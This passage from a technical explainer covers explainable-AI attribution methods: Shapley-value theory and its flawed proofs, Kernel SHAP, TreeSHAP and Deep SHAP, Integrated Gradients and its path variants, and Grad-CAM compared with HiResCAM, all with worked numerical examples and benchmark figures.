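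Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their premises because they mistakenly believed that consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis (van Batenburg, 2025), gives a counterexample that uses one fixed order of arrival. If fever always comes first, it scores 5 and cough scores −3, which add up to 2. The scores are also consistent, because each is one of the feature's contributions and so cannot fall if all of that feature's contributions rise or stay the same. (Saabas's method is not consistent, because its order changes with the tree.) Fisher shows that any weighting of the orders also works, and traces the error to one line of the proof, which assumes that the names of the features cannot matter.

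Van Batenburg proves the full uniqueness result by adding symmetry, provided that symmetry and consistency apply only to the features present in the input. Symmetry is easy to add, but it is a substantive assumption. Fisher gives the example of a doctor who examines a painful arm and then orders an X-ray. The examination changes the doctor's estimate a lot if it comes first, and perhaps not at all if it comes after the X-ray. Doctors almost always examine the arm first, but Shapley values give both orders equal weight, so they can understate how much the examination contributes in practice.

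The formula printed with Lundberg and Lee's theorem is also wrong. Van Batenburg applies it to an input where two features are present and a third is absent. The model outputs 0 with neither of the two features, 1 with either one alone and 2 with both. The printed formula gives each of them 1/2, which adds up to 1 instead of 2. The formula given earlier in this section gives each of them 1 if M counts only the features present in the input.

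Even the corrected theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function, because it selects one way of dividing the outputs v(S) but does not determine what those outputs should be. In the earlier example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, changing the baseline changed the Shapley values, and both sets of values satisfy every premise. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional value function, the expected output given the features in the coalition, but many implementations use a marginal one, which ignores correlations between present and absent features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only if the features are independent. Two analysts can therefore report different Shapley values for the same prediction.

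The additive form also loses information about interactions. A score of 1 for each symptom doesn't show that either symptom alone is worth 5 or that the two interact strongly. Lundberg and colleagues address this with SHAP interaction values, a table with a main effect for each feature and an interaction effect for each pair. For the sickness score, the main effects are 5 and 5, and the interaction of −8 is split into two cells of −4. The table still adds up to 2, but it has M² entries instead of M, so it is harder to read when there are many features.

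### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values for any model with black-box access. Like LIME, it switches features on and off, runs the model on the results and fits a weighted linear model. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted weights equal the Shapley values if the regression covers all coalitions, has no penalty on complexity and uses the kernel

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

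where |z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one feature has weight 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4, a coalition of two has weight 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8, and a coalition of three has weight 3/(4 × 3 × 1) = 1/4. The weights of the empty and full coalitions are infinite. In practice, the software treats these as constraints: the fitted model must equal the base value with no features present and the prediction with all of them present.

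LIME's kernel always gives more weight to copies closer to the original input, while the Shapley kernel gives a coalition with only one feature present as much weight as a coalition with only one feature missing. The Shapley value depends on both kinds of coalition, because the first shows what a feature adds on its own and the second shows what the model loses without it.

For the sickness score, the constraints set φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 2. The two remaining coalitions, fever alone and cough alone, have equal weight and an output of 5, so the regression minimises (5 − φ₁)² + (5 − φ₂)². The solution is φ₁ = φ₂ = 1. For a patient with one symptom, the fitted model therefore predicts 1, although the sickness score is 5. Kernel SHAP can thus return exact Shapley values even when its linear model fits the original model poorly, and scores that add up to the prediction are not evidence of a good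 fit.

Regression uses model runs efficiently. *PolySHAP* (2026) points out that regression uses each evaluated coalition to estimate all the Shapley values, whereas methods that sample contributions directly use it for at most two. Lundberg and Lee compared the two approaches on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times and found that Kernel SHAP, which uses regression, needed fewer model runs than direct sampling to reach a given accuracy. LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

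The main obstacle is still the number of coalitions, which doubles with every added feature. If absent features take values from background data, each coalition also needs one model run per background example, so 1,000 coalitions and 100 examples require 100,000 runs. Lundberg and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm for every kind of model is very unlikely to exist. Kernel SHAP therefore samples a small fraction of the coalitions, so its scores vary from run to run.

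### Better estimates from the same number of runs

Paired sampling is a simple way to reduce this variation. It evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. This helps because Shapley values don't depend on any part of the value function that is the same for a coalition and its complement, but that part adds noise when sampling is unpaired. In the sickness score, fever alone and cough alone are complements and both score 5, so replacing both 5s with 50 doesn't change the Shapley values.

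*PolySHAP* extends the regression with terms for features that act together and still returns the exact Shapley values when fitted to every coalition. In its experiments, the estimates were more accurate than those from Kernel SHAP or from sampling whole orders. The paper also proves that Kernel SHAP with paired sampling is equivalent to PolySHAP with terms for pairs of features, so paired sampling gives the benefit of modelling pairwise interactions without fitting them.

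According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), the most effective estimators fit a structured model whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute, and use those values as the estimate. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model. LeverageSHAP (2025) does too, but samples the coalitions differently. Other estimators fit polynomials or trees. A 2025 benchmark cited in *PolySHAP* ranked four methods as the most accurate: a tree-based estimator, LeverageSHAP, Kernel SHAP and sampling of whole orders. Kernel SHAP, the original method from 2017, was therefore still competitive.

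Other papers bound or estimate the error. *Adalina* (2026) gives a bound for a modified Kernel SHAP in which the number of coalitions to evaluate grows in proportion to (n/ε²) log(1/δ), where n is the number of features, ε the allowed error and δ the probability of exceeding it. Doubling the number of features therefore about doubles the evaluations needed, while halving the allowed error quadruples them. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) never draws the same coalition twice. Its accuracy is similar to that of an improved version of Kernel SHAP in the shapr package, but its sampling scheme also allows a standard error to be reported with each score. *ShapleyOG* (2026) proposes an adaptive estimator based on Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction.

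All these methods estimate the Shapley values of a value function that the user has already chosen. They make the scores more precise, but they can't correct a poor choice of background data.

### TreeSHAP

For models built from decision trees, sampling is unnecessary. Lundberg and colleagues published TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time.

The tree's structure determines the output for each coalition. At a split on a feature in the coalition, the calculation follows the branch that matches the input. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the number of training examples in each. In Model A above, if the coalition contains only fever, the calculation follows the fever branch and averages 80 and 0 to get 40. Repeating this for every coalition takes time proportional to TL2ᴹ, where T is the number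 of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M the number of features.

TreeSHAP handles all the coalitions in one pass through a tree, without listing them one by one, because whether a coalition reaches a leaf depends only on the features on the path to that leaf. On the way down, it records what proportion of the coalitions would follow each branch, with a separate entry for each coalition size because the Shapley formula weights sizes differently. At each leaf, it removes the path's features from the record one at a time to calculate how much the leaf contributes to each feature's score. A feature's score for a forest is the sum of its scores for the trees.

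TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to TLD², where D is the maximum depth of a tree. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, TLD² is about 10⁸, while TL2ᴹ is about 10³⁶. TreeSHAP explained a prediction of such a model in 0.08 seconds. This speed also matters for smaller models when there are many predictions to explain. In a study of kidney disease with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time for precise scores and more than three years for precise interaction values.

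The results are exact, with no sampling noise, but only for the value function that the tree traversal defines. A second version of the algorithm fills in absent features from background examples, and its running time grows with the number of examples. This version can also explain the model's error instead of its output. Lundberg and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms changed clearly at that point.

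### Deep SHAP and Linear SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP is a fast way to approximate Shapley values for neural networks. It splits the network into small components whose Shapley values are easy to compute, such as a weighted sum or a single ReLU. For each input to a component, it divides the change in output credited to that input by the difference between the input and its average value. These ratios, called multipliers, come from DeepLIFT, and Deep SHAP combines them backwards through the network with the chain rule.

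The combination is inexact because it treats each non-linear component as a straight line. An example is f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the average input. The sum inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the ReLU's multiplier is 2/3. Deep SHAP then gives x₁ a score of 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 and x₂ a score of 0.67. Changing only x₁ to 1 raises the output to 1, and changing only x₂ to 1 leaves it at 0, so the exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2, so checking completeness does not reveal the error.

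Lundberg and Lee also tested whether scores closer to Shapley values are more useful on images. They took pictures of handwritten eights and removed the 20% of pixels that, according to each method, would do most to turn an 8 into a 3. Over 20 images, Kernel SHAP and a new version of DeepLIFT designed to approximate Shapley values more closely performed better. The experiment used a small sample and a single task, and it did not test Deep SHAP on larger networks.

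For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M + b, there is nothing to approximate if the features are independent. A feature then adds the same amount in every order, and its score is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

where E[xᵢ] is the feature's average. Lundberg and Lee print the base value φ₀ as the intercept b, but this breaks local accuracy unless the terms wᵢE[xᵢ] happen to add up to zero. The base value has to be the mean prediction, w₁E[x₁] + … + w_M E[x_M] + b, as it is in their general definition of SHAP. For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 5, with averages of 1 and 2. The input (2, 1) has the prediction 13 and the scores 3 and −2. The mean prediction is 12, and 12 + 3 − 2 = 13. Starting from the intercept would give 5 + 3 − 2 = 6.

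Under this formula, a SHAP score near zero can mean that the feature has little weight in the model or that its value in this case is close to average.

### From single predictions to a whole dataset

Fast algorithms make it practical to explain every prediction in a dataset and combine the results. The most common summary is the average absolute score of each feature, which analysts usually show as a bar chart. Averaging the signed scores would be useless for a linear model, since wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) averages to zero.

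Gain and split count, the main alternatives for trees, have the same weakness as Saabas's method. Gain adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the model's error, and split count is the number of those splits. Lundberg and colleagues show that both rank fever above cough in Model B, although cough has the larger effect. The average absolute SHAP score ranks cough first, and so does permutation importance, which measures how much the error grows when a feature's values are shuffled.

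An average still doesn't show whether an effect is common or rare. A feature that scores 0.1 for everyone has the same average as one that scores 10 for one person in a hundred and 0 for the rest. Lundberg and colleagues therefore recommend plotting every person's score as a dot, with one row per feature. They did this for a model that predicts the risk of death, trained on data from 14,407 Americans examined in a national health survey in the early 1970s. Blood protein ranked low by average score, but high levels greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people.

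Plotting one feature's scores against its values shows how its effect varies, while a bar chart of average scores shows only that the feature matters. Among people with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the score for blood pressure ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 on the model's logarithmic risk scale. Age explained most of this spread, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

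## Integrated Gradients: adding up slopes along a path

In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the curve is flat at x = 2, so the slope there doesn't reflect the output's rise from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from a baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

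### From the integral to a sum

With several features, the method moves all of them together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. A number α between 0 and 1 marks the position on the line, so at α = 0.25 every feature has covered a quarter of its change. If the baseline is a black image, the points on the line are darker copies of the photograph. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

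The integral is the feature's average slope along the line. Software approximates it by a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Each step takes one gradient computation for all features together, so an image with 10,000 pixels needs no more steps than one with 100.

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the line consists of the points (α, α). The slope for x₁ is the value of x₂, which is α, and its average between 0 and 1 is 1/2. By the same reasoning x₂ also scores 1/2. The sum gives slightly more, (m + 1)/(2m) for each feature:

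| Steps | Score of each feature | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 300 | 0.502 | 1.003 |
| Exact integral | 0.5 | 1 |

The sum overshoots because it takes the slope at the end of each step, where it is highest. Averaging the slopes at both ends of each step would give exactly 1/2 here.

The exact scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), so a user can detect approximation error by comparing the total of the approximate scores with that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend making this check and adding steps if the two disagree. In their experience, 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the difference.

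Models whose slope changes abruptly need more steps. Suppose the output rises by 1 within one hundredth of the path and is flat elsewhere. The scores should add up to 1, but with 20 steps they add up to 5 if one step lands on the rise and 0 if none does. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which they describe as highly non-linear.

A correct total does not guarantee correct scores, because errors can cancel. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the scores for the path between them should sum to 0. The exact scores are 1 and −1, but a single step using the gradient at (1, 1) gives 2 and −2, which also sum to 0.

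### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

d/dα f(x′ + α(x − x′)) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the scores.

This argument requires the function to have a slope along the path, but networks with ReLUs have creases where the slope is undefined. The original paper's only condition was that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak and prove completeness under stricter conditions: the function's steepness must have an upper limit, and the function must have a gradient at almost every point on the path. A path that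 only crosses a crease causes no problem, but for max(x₁, x₂), the straight path between (0, 0) and (1, 1) runs entirely along the crease, so the scores are undefined.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by axioms because they distrusted experiments. If altering the highest-scoring pixels lowers a network's confidence, the scores may be good, or the confidence may have dropped because the altered image is unlike those the network saw in training. They found no test that could tell whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the model or unnatural test data.

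| Axiom | Requirement | Why Integrated Gradients meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature's score is not 0 | The other features have not changed and score 0, so this one gets the whole difference |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | The scores depend only on the function's slopes |
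| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores 0 | Its slope is 0 everywhere |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores | Slopes and integrals have the same property |
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) | The fundamental theorem of calculus |
| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the function, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores | The two stay equal along the line, so their slopes do too |

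Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the flat curve showed. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g have the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both output 1, and Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g, because it works through the layers one at a time and the two networks subtract 1 in different layers.

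### Is the straight line the only choice?

Any other route from the baseline to the input also yields scores. If γ(α) is the position on the route, a path method gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × (dγᵢ/dα) dα

These scores satisfy completeness for the same reason as before, but they depend on the path. Lerma and Lucas show this for the function x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where x₁'s score is the area below the path in the unit square and x₂'s is the area above it. The diagonal gives each input 1/2. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives x₁ 1/3 and x₂ 2/3, and raising x₁ to 1 before changing x₂ gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1.

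Economists had already studied this problem under the name cost sharing, where the participants in a joint project have different demands and must divide the total cost. Integrated Gradients is the rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, with features in place of demands and the model's output in place of the cost. Sundararajan and colleagues drew on this literature for two uniqueness claims, though later work found gaps in both. The first is that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second is that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

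The first claim relies on a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the theorem does not hold for neural networks. The theorem is about cost sharing, where higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its features can have negative scores. The theorem covers averages over paths on which each feature moves in only one direction, but once negative scores are allowed, paths on which a feature reverses direction also satisfy the four axioms.

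A path for x₁x₂ could go around the unit square from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), return to (0, 0), and then follow the diagonal to (1, 1). This gives x₁ a score of −1/2 and x₂ a score of 3/2. The scores add up to the correct total of 1, but the negative score is absurd because raising x₁ never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such results with an additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, the axiom requires every feature's score to be at least 0. For smooth functions, a method satisfies this axiom along with linearity, dummy and completeness if and only if it averages attributions over one-directional paths. The result extends to ReLU networks where almost none of those paths run along creases. Shapley values are also such an average,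 so these axioms do not single out the straight-line path used by Integrated Gradients.

The second claim fails because the symmetry axiom says so little. It applies only when two features have equal baseline values and equal input values, and otherwise leaves the path free. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example of a path that is straight when all features change by the same amount and curved otherwise:

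γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

For the function x₁x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), this path gives x₁ a score of 0.4 and x₂ a score of 0.1, while the straight line gives each 0.25. Both methods preserve symmetry.

The missing assumption is affine scale invariance, which means the scores don't depend on the units of the features. A model that takes a temperature in Celsius should yield the same scores as one that takes it in Fahrenheit and converts it. Rescaling can turn any baseline into (0, …, 0) and any input that differs from it in every feature into (1, …, 1), so one path between those two points determines all the others. Every feature goes from 0 to 1 on that path, so by symmetry the path must be the diagonal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn thus prove that Integrated Gradients is the only one-directional path method that satisfies both axioms.

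The repaired theorem is sound, but it covers only methods that use a single path. Shapley values also satisfy symmetry and affine scale invariance, but the theorem excludes them because they average over many paths. This averaging takes more computation, but it is no reason to think Shapley values divide the credit less well.

### Where it disagrees with Shapley values

A Shapley value averages over all paths that switch features from baseline to input one at a time. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on x₁x₂ but not always on min(x₁, x₂). Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line between them, x₂ is always three times x₁, so the minimum is always x₁, and Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. If the features change one at a time, the first change leaves the minimum at 0 and the second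 raises it to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. The argument for Integrated Gradients is that x₁ is the bottleneck, so a small change to x₂ would not affect the output. But resetting x₂ to its baseline would wipe out the whole output, which favours Shapley values because Integrated Gradients gives x₂ a score of 0.

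Integrated Gradients is also unstable in this example. At (1, 1.01) the scores are 1 and 0, and at (1.01, 1) they are 0 and 1, while the Shapley values stay at 1/2 each. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the scores for ReLU networks can be arbitrarily sensitive to small changes in the input. They also prove an upper limit on this sensitivity for models whose gradient changes gradually.

Shapley values look worse on other functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). Shapley values split the output equally, since it is 0 unless both features are present. Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to how many times each feature appears in the product, so x₁ gets 100/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard the Integrated Gradients split as fairer, but they doubt that any one method is best, because cost-sharing theory has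 shown that no rule can have every desirable property.

For large networks, a more practical reason to choose Integrated Gradients is that it takes less computation than Shapley values. Adding the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs of the network, and a Shapley value averages over many orders. Shapley values also require inputs with some features at their baseline values and others not. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these inputs may be so unlike the training data that they distort the scores.

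### What it found in real networks

In the original paper, Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In the image they show, the scores concentrate on a few spots that look like lesions. The edges of the lesions score positively and their interiors negatively, which suggests that the network relies on the boundaries. The match with visible lesions is encouraging, but this is only one image, and a map can highlight what a doctor sees even if the network uses something else.

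The results were more surprising for a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. Most high-scoring phrases made sense, such as "how many" for questions with numeric answers. But the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer, a correlation the network shouldn't rely on.

The strongest evidence comes from networks that predict whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. In a second network, several atoms in the same molecule had identical attribution scores although their neighbours differed. Sundararajan and colleagues examined the architecture and found a design flaw, which they could confirm without relying on the scores. The network did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so any two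 atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind contributed identically, whatever they were bonded to.

The same integral can also score a network's internal neurons, a use that later became important for language models.

### Noise along the path

On photographs, Integrated Gradients often produces speckled maps, with high scores scattered over the background. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace part of this noise to the use of a straight path. In one of their examples, the output hardly changes over the last 70% of the path, but the slopes for individual pixels remain large. The effects of different pixels cancel when added together, even though each pixel's own effects do not cancel along the path. Because the slopes at neighbouring steps are similar, averaging over the path does not remove the noise, and irrelevant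 pixels accumulate scores.

Guided Integrated Gradients chooses the path as it goes. At each step, it moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest slopes, out of those that have not yet reached their final values. It leaves pixels with steep slopes until later, when those slopes may have shrunk. Completeness still holds, because this is also a path from the baseline to the input. To keep the path from straying too far from the straight line, the user can add anchors, which are points on that line that the path must pass through.

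Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the maps with areas that people had marked in the images. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement, and random scores would give 0.5. The ImageNet column is for the Inception network, and the retina column covers 165 images.

| Method | ImageNet photographs | Retina images |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, which ignores the network | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Gradients | 0.634 | 0.801 |
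| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input | 0.773 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.837 |

Guided Integrated Gradients beats the original on both sets if it uses anchors. SmoothGrad, a simpler method that averages over noisy copies of the image, does even better on photographs but much worse on retina images, where the relevant spots are small. The edge detector comes close to Integrated Gradients on ImageNet and beats it on Open Images, by 0.606 to 0.557. The comparison therefore measures how well a map outlines objects more than whether it explains the network.

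A second test in the same paper, which does not depend on human judgement, computes scores along a closed route from an image through two others and back. Every such route has a reverse route with opposite scores, so each pixel's average score over all routes is 0. On the three networks tested, the squared error of Guided Integrated Gradients was 19%, 24% and 28% of that of the original Integrated Gradients.

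Researchers have proposed many other paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several, including Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Other methods use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to keep the points on the path similar to real data.

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, look for a path that avoids regions with steep slopes. They tested this method on 100 photographs by masking the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. Averaged over different amounts of masking, the fall was 0.27 for their method and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. But their method took about 14 minutes per image, while Integrated Gradients took one second.

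Salek and Enguehard also present a theorem that positive and negative scores never cancel on an ideal path of this kind, but a simple linear model is a counterexample. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of 1 and −1, although the output is 0 at both points. These scores are correct, so cancellation is not in itself a sign of noise.

Another approach keeps the straight line but weights its parts differently. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average the scores over baselines drawn from the line. They prove that this is the same as giving each slope a weight, which for evenly spread baselines rises from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input. According to their analysis, the variance due to gradient noise falls to a third. But the scores also shrink. If the slope is constant, they halve, while the standard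 deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its former size, so the noise grows relative to the scores.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the baseline with a target for the network's output. Starting from the image, the method changes the pixels until the network gives all classes about the same probability, and adds up the slopes along the way. In the most recent comparison, which tested FRInGe against ten existing methods on six image networks, no method was clearly best.

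One of Martino and Tschiatschek's tests starts from a blurred image and restores its pixels in order of their scores, measuring how quickly the network's confidence recovers. On the Inception network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.647, FRInGe 0.709 and Blur Integrated Gradients 0.758. They note that the test may favour Blur Integrated Gradients, since both use blurring. When the measure also took into account how well the size of the pixels' scores matched the recovery in confidence, FRInGe had a better average than any of the existing methods on five of the six networks. When slight noise was added to the images, Integrated Gradients' scores changed less than FRInGe's on four networks and more on the other two.

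## Grad-CAM: locating image regions from a network's last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap of the image regions that raised a network's score for a chosen class. Like Integrated Gradients, it uses the gradient of that score, but it takes the gradient with respect to the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of responses called a feature map, which class activation mapping also uses. In the last convolutional layer, filters tend to respond to meaningful patterns such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still show roughly where those patterns are in the image.

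Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it encodes both what is in an image and where it is. Heatmaps from earlier layers located objects progressively less well.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map, Z the number of positions in it, and y the score for the class before the network converts scores to probabilities. A backward pass gives the slope of y with respect to every number in every map. Grad-CAM averages these slopes over the positions to get one weight per map:

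αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to 0:

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Finally, the software enlarges the result to the size of the image and rescales it so that the highest value is 1. For VGG-16, the network in most of the original experiments, L is a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Thin objects such as bicycles can disappear at this resolution.

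Suppose a layer has two 2 × 2 maps. Map A, with weight 0.5, is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Map B, with weight −0.25, is 4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The ReLU then changes the −1 to 0 and leaves the 2 unchanged.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes. In their test of how well the maps locate objects, keeping negative values raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. To see the evidence against a class, a user can reverse the sign of the slopes. The weights in the example then become −0.5 and 0.25 and the sums become −2 and 1, so only the bottom right remains on the map.

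The rescaling discards information about how strong the evidence was. If every number in the example were a hundred times smaller, the heatmap would look the same, so its brightness cannot be compared between images or classes.

The score y can be any output that has a gradient, including a word in a caption or an answer to a question. One example paired a photograph of a fire hydrant with a question about its colour. The heatmap for "red" covered the red lower part, and the heatmap for "yellow" covered the yellow cap.

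### Class activation mapping as a special case

Class activation mapping, described earlier, works only on networks whose class score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages:

y = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

In such a network, the slope for map k is wₖ/Z at every position, so averaging the slopes loses no information. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore the same as those of class activation mapping, except for a factor of 1/Z that rescaling removes. Before the ReLU, the values in the Grad-CAM map add up to the class score minus any constant term in the final layer.

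Grad-CAM also works on networks with other final layers, without the retraining that Zhou and colleagues needed. In those networks the gradients can differ between positions, so a single weight per feature map can misrepresent them.

### What averaging loses

Suppose a 2 × 2 map has the value 4 at the top left and bottom right. The slope of the class score is +1 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right and 0 at the other two positions. The average slope is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of 0 and leaves it out of the explanation. But if the rest of the network is linear, the top left raises the score by 4 and the bottom right lowers it by 4.

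Averaging can also highlight a place that doesn't affect the output. If the slope is 1 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right, the average over the four positions is 1/4, and Grad-CAM gives both places a score of 1.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose to skip the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each number in a map by its own slope and then adds up the maps:

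Hᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) × Aᵏᵢⱼ

This gives 4 and −4 in the first example and 4 and 0 in the second. If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, HiResCAM is exact, because the slopes are that layer's weights and the products are the terms the network adds up to compute the score. With several layers after the maps, as in VGG-16, the slopes depend on the input and can vanish where the network saturates, so neither method is guaranteed to be exact.

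Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the averaging problem on a network that could not use part of its input. They modified VGG-16 by fixing at 0 all the weights connecting the lower 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps to the next layer. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs, with the correct class among its top five predictions 87% of the time. On images with one object in the used part and another of the same class in the unused part, Grad-CAM and related methods highlighted much of the unused part. HiResCAM gives the disconnected rows a score of exactly 0, because their slopes are 0.

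The experiment also shows that a position in the grid corresponds only loosely to a place in the image. The disconnected rows made up 64% of the grid, but only the bottom 24% of the image had no effect on the network's output. Each number in a late feature map depends on a wide area of pixels, so the remaining rows still contained information from well below their position. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image hides this overlap, and HiResCAM does not remove it.

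The effect of the averaging depends on the network. Draelos and Carin prove that class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical results at the last convolutional layer of ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, which all end in average pooling. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) shows very similar Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for two malware files converted to images. But on chest scans, Draelos and Carin found cases where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs and Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall for the same prediction of a lung abnormality. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map would mistakenly conclude that the network had based its prediction on the wrong part of the body.

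### Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

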